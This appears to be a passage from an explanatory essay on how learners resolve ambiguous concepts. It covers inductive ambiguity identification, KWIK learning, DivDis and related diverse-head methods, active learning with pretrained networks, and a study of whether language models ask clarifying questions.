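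The comparison also depends on how learners receive the examples and give their answers. In Shepard's task, people had to remember earlier objects, whereas a language model can have every earlier trial in its prompt. Some of Claude 2's speed may therefore come from having a better record of the examples rather than a better way of learning from them. A fairer test would keep the earlier objects on the screen for people, as the "wudsy" experiment did, or limit how many earlier trials the model's prompt includes.

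The wording of a prompt can change the answer even when the examples stay the same, as it did for both people and a vision-language model on the cue-conflict images. A difference between people and a model found with one prompt might therefore disappear with another. Testing both with several wordings would show whether the difference persists.

People also differ from one another. In the data that Lake and colleagues used for Shepard's types, younger adults were right 78.6% of the time and older adults 65.9%, so a model that matched one group would not match the other.

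## Finding the rival concepts and choosing between them

A person who sees three red cubes labelled "dax" can ask whether the word refers to shape or colour, but ordinary training settles on one concept without any such check. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) uses the term *inductive ambiguity identification* for the ability to detect when training data leave the label of a new item open, and then to ask a person. In the tank story, a system with this ability would detect that all its tank photographs came from cloudy days and ask about a tank in sunshine.

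### Querying the edge of the wrong concept

A learner can ask many questions and still miss the ambiguity. Suppose the tank network considers only rules of the form "it's a tank if the brightness is below $t$". Its photographs of tanks have a brightness of at most 40 out of 100, and its photographs of empty forests have a brightness of at least 60, so $t$ lies between 40 and 60. The most efficient question is about a picture with a brightness of 50, because either answer halves the range. If the learner makes its own pictures, this one might be a plain grey rectangle. The user says it isn't a tank, which puts $t$ between 40 and 50. Five such questions narrow the range to about 0.6, but the learner still hasn't found out that brightness is the wrong concept, even though every answer was correct.

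A grey rectangle with a brightness of 30 would have exposed the mistake, because the brightness rule labels it a tank. But every threshold still under consideration gives it that label, so the learner has no reason to request the correct one. To discover the ambiguity, the learner has to compare brightness rules with another kind of rule.

Taylor and colleagues discuss a framework called KWIK ("knows what it knows"), in which a learner keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and labels an item only if they all agree. Otherwise it outputs "don't know", and a person can supply the label. With one hypothesis about tanks and another about brightness, it would output "don't know" for a bright picture of a tank. If one of its hypotheses is right, the learner outputs "don't know" only a limited number of times and eventually behaves well. In 2016, efficient algorithms existed only for simple sets of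 hypotheses, such as a short list, and someone had to choose the hypotheses.

### Training heads to disagree

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, proposed a method, DivDis, in which training itself produces the rival concepts. It uses labelled examples plus unlabelled items from the setting where the network will work. One network processes each input and passes the result to two or more output layers, called heads, each of which gives its own label. Training minimises

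$$\sum_i L_{\text{fit}}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(f_i, f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i L_{\text{reg}}(f_i)$$

where $f_i$ is the rule that head $i$ applies and the two constants $\lambda$ set the relative importance of the terms. The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss, so every head has to fit the labelled examples. The second is the mutual information between two heads' labels on the unlabelled items, which measures how well one head's label predicts the other's. The third keeps each head's overall share of each label close to an expected share, so that no head gives every unlabelled item the same label.

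Lee, Yao and Finn did not reward disagreement alone, because a head could then give the opposite of the "cube" head's answer on every unlabelled item and still depend only on shape. Mutual information is as high for that pair as for two identical heads, since each head's answers perfectly predict the other's.

Suppose the labelled examples are red cubes (daxes) and blue balls (not daxes), and training has produced one head for "cube" and one for "red". There are 200 unlabelled items:

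| Item | Number | "Cube" head | "Red" head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cubes | 70 | Dax | Dax |
| Blue balls | 70 | Not a dax | Not a dax |
| Blue cubes | 30 | Dax | Not a dax |
| Red balls | 30 | Not a dax | Dax |

The heads disagree on 60 items. If the user meant either "cube" or "red", one correct label on any of those 60 is enough to tell which, while labels on the other 140 don't help because the heads agree on them. DivDis therefore ranks the unlabelled items by how much the heads disagree and asks a person to label the top ones. Someone who picked items at random would need nine labels for a 95% chance of including one of the 60.

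Real heads make other mistakes too, which raises the number of labels needed. Lee, Yao and Finn prove that the following number of random labels is enough to pick the best of $N$ heads with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$m = \frac{2(\ln 2N + \ln\frac{1}{\delta})}{\Delta^2}$$

$\Delta$ is the gap in error rate between the best head and the second best. In the example, $\Delta = 60/200 = 0.3$, so $\delta = 0.05$ gives 98 labels. This is much higher than nine because the bound also covers cases where the best head is sometimes wrong.

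A person can also choose a head without labelling anything, by looking at which parts of a picture each head relies on. Lee, Yao and Finn made heat maps of these parts for the pictures in which a handwritten digit always accompanies the same kind of vehicle. One head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle, so the heat maps for a single training picture were enough to tell the heads apart.

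### How well it worked

In one test, the labelled photographs showed waterbirds only on water and landbirds only on land. The score was accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Ordinary training scored 7.0%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests the network mostly classified the backgrounds. Training two separate networks and using labels to choose the better one scored 36.0%. DivDis, with two heads and 16 labels, scored 82.4%. The separate networks had the same inductive bias, so choosing between them helped little.

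DivDis did less well when one of the rival features was hard to learn. One test used pictures made of four small images, each of which predicted the label. On the handwritten digits, the best of four heads was 99.4% accurate. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the hardest feature, the best head was 53.4% accurate, against an upper bound of 68.7%.

The gain was also small on a naturally occurring problem. Many chest X-rays of people with a collapsed lung show a drain that doctors inserted to treat it, so a network can learn to detect drains instead of the condition. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the score from 0.717 to 0.737, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers had also selected the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a drain, which they could do only because they already knew about the rival concept.

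### When the right concept is missing

If the user in the worked example meant "red cube", none of the 60 conflict items is a dax. A label on a blue cube favours the "red" head and a label on a red ball favours the "cube" head, so a single label always makes one head look correct, although each is wrong about 30 of the 200 items. Labelling one conflict item of each type would reveal the problem, because neither head gets both right. Several labels are therefore worth collecting even when one seems to settle the matter.

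The unlabelled data can also fail to separate the rival concepts. If all 200 items were red cubes and blue balls, "cube" and "red" would give identical labels, so no label could be used to choose between them. Training could lower the mutual information only by making a head mislabel some of the red cubes or blue balls, perhaps because of incidental differences in lighting.

DivDis works best with a particular proportion of conflict items, so having some isn't always enough. When two heads each label half the items as daxes, their mutual information is zero only if they disagree on exactly half the items. The "cube" and "red" heads disagree on 30%, so their mutual information is 0.12 bits, compared with 1 bit for identical heads. Training can therefore still reduce the penalty by pushing the heads away from the two real concepts.

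Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, confirmed this on the digit-and-vehicle pictures. DivDis did best when the two features conflicted in half of the unlabelled pictures, while D-BAT, a similar method that rewards disagreement directly, did best when they conflicted in all of them. Each method lost up to 30 points of accuracy at other proportions. Bird and background conflict in half of the unlabelled bird photographs that Lee, Yao and Finn used, so the 82.4% was measured at the proportion that suits DivDis best.

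Benoit and colleagues also show that these methods still depend on the network's inductive bias. As in Mitchell's counting argument, a sufficiently flexible network could label the 200 other items in any of $2^{200}$ ways. They prove that 399 heads could all fit the training data, with any two agreeing on at most half of the 200 items, and that none of them would have to do better than chance. DivDis finds useful rivals when the network already favours labellings based on features such as shape and colour over arbitrary ones. In tests on bird photographs and on pictures of household and office objects, switching from the best pretrained network to the second best lowered scores by between 10 and 20 points. Adding heads did not make up the loss. With the second-best network for the bird photographs, DivDis scored between 48% and 52% with anywhere from two to five heads.

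### Reweighting heads for one user

In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to reward models, where the rival concepts are different people's standards for a good answer. They trained 100 heads on the same comparisons and kept them different by adding the output of a fixed random network to each. The method then uses a few labelled comparisons from a new user to weight each head by $e^{-k}$, where $k$ is the number of those comparisons the head got wrong. A head with no mistakes counts about 20 times as much as a head with three.

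The gains on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, were small. A model with 2 billion weights scored 88.4% initially, 86.5% after the method used one labelled comparison per type of task, 88.5% after five and 89.7% after ten. On four datasets where the setting changed but the users' preferences did not, reweighting the heads was no better than a plain average of them. The researchers suspect that no combination of the heads could produce the right behaviour there.

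*Diversify and Conquer* (2025) uses disagreement between heads for a different purpose, to flag unlabelled items that belong to none of the known categories.

### Letting the model choose what to ask

A network with a single output can also select items for a person to label, a method called active learning. In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) repeatedly fine-tuned a network, asked for labels on the items it was least confident about, and added the newly labelled items to the training set.

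Requesting labels for items with predicted probabilities near 50% finds conflict items only if the network has learned something about both features. Suppose a network adds a score for shape to a score for colour and converts the total into a probability with the function $\sigma$ that reward models use. If "cube" and "red" each add 2 and "ball" and "blue" each subtract 2, a red cube has a 98% probability of being a dax and a blue cube 50%, so this method requests a label for the blue cube. If the network uses colour alone, with "red" adding 4 and "blue" subtracting 4, it gives the blue cube a 2% probability, and the method doesn't request a label for it.

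The table compares this method with labelling the same number of items at random:

| Task | Gain in accuracy (points) | Reduction in labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | 11 | 5 times fewer |
| Species in wildlife-camera photographs | 9 | 1.8 times fewer |
| Whether a photograph shows a person | 2 | 1.6 times fewer |
| Star rating of a product review | 1 | 1.3 times fewer |

About 5% of the available bird photographs showed a bird on the wrong background. The network selected these much more often than random selection would have, but its advantage over random selection shrank when the researchers made them more common.

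All of these networks had already trained on other data. Image networks that started from random weights did no better, or did worse, when they chose which examples to have labelled. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes the relevant features easier to separate. A linear classifier identified the combination of bird and background from a pretrained network's activity 40% of the time, compared with 31% for an untrained network and 25% for guessing. The difference between the pretrained and untrained networks seems too small to be the whole explanation. Even pretrained networks did no better by choosing examples than with random selection on tissue samples and satellite images, which look very different from the photographs they had trained on.

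### Asking in words

A language model could ask which concept the user meant, without needing a conflict item. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested whether models do this with ambiguous questions, such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. They gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous.

When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. They also classed many clear questions as ambiguous, so part of that success came from a tendency to answer "ambiguous". When given only the question, the models nearly always answered it. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but for at most about 5% of ambiguous questions. Models asked for clarification even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages. Su and Cardie think training rewards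 direct answers. The models were GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and Qwen2.5, all well behind current ones.

The low rate of clarifying questions may overstate the problem, because a helpful answer that named the actress in each film would apparently count as a direct answer. The study also concerns ambiguous questions rather than ambiguous labels. A reader can see that "Who played Annie?" leaves out the year, but to notice that "dax" is ambiguous, they must compare several examples and find two rules that fit them all. A direct test would show a model three red cubes labelled "dax", ask whether a blue cube is also a "dax", and count how often the model asked about shape and colour before answering.

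### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | What it needs | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| More varied training examples | Labelled conflict items | Finds or makes items that separate the concepts |
| Verbal description | A model that understands the description and can apply it | States the intended concept |
| Diverse heads | Unlabelled conflict items and a head close to the intended concept | Labels a few items or inspects the heads |
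| Active learning | Unlabelled conflict items and, in these tests, a pretrained network | Labels a new batch in each round |
| Clarifying question | A model that notices the ambiguity and asks | Answers the question |

A designer who suspects a particular rival concept can collect examples that rule it out, which is probably the most reliable remedy. A user who doesn't know the rival can instead describe the intended concept, if they can put it into words. In the experiments on film reviews, though, an instruction worked far better for topic than for punctuation. Diverse heads and active learning suit a user who can recognise a dax but can't define one. Neither method requires anyone to have thought of the rival beforehand, but both fail if the unlabelled data contain only red cubes and blue balls. A clarifying question would still work with those data if the model could form both concepts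 from the examples alone.
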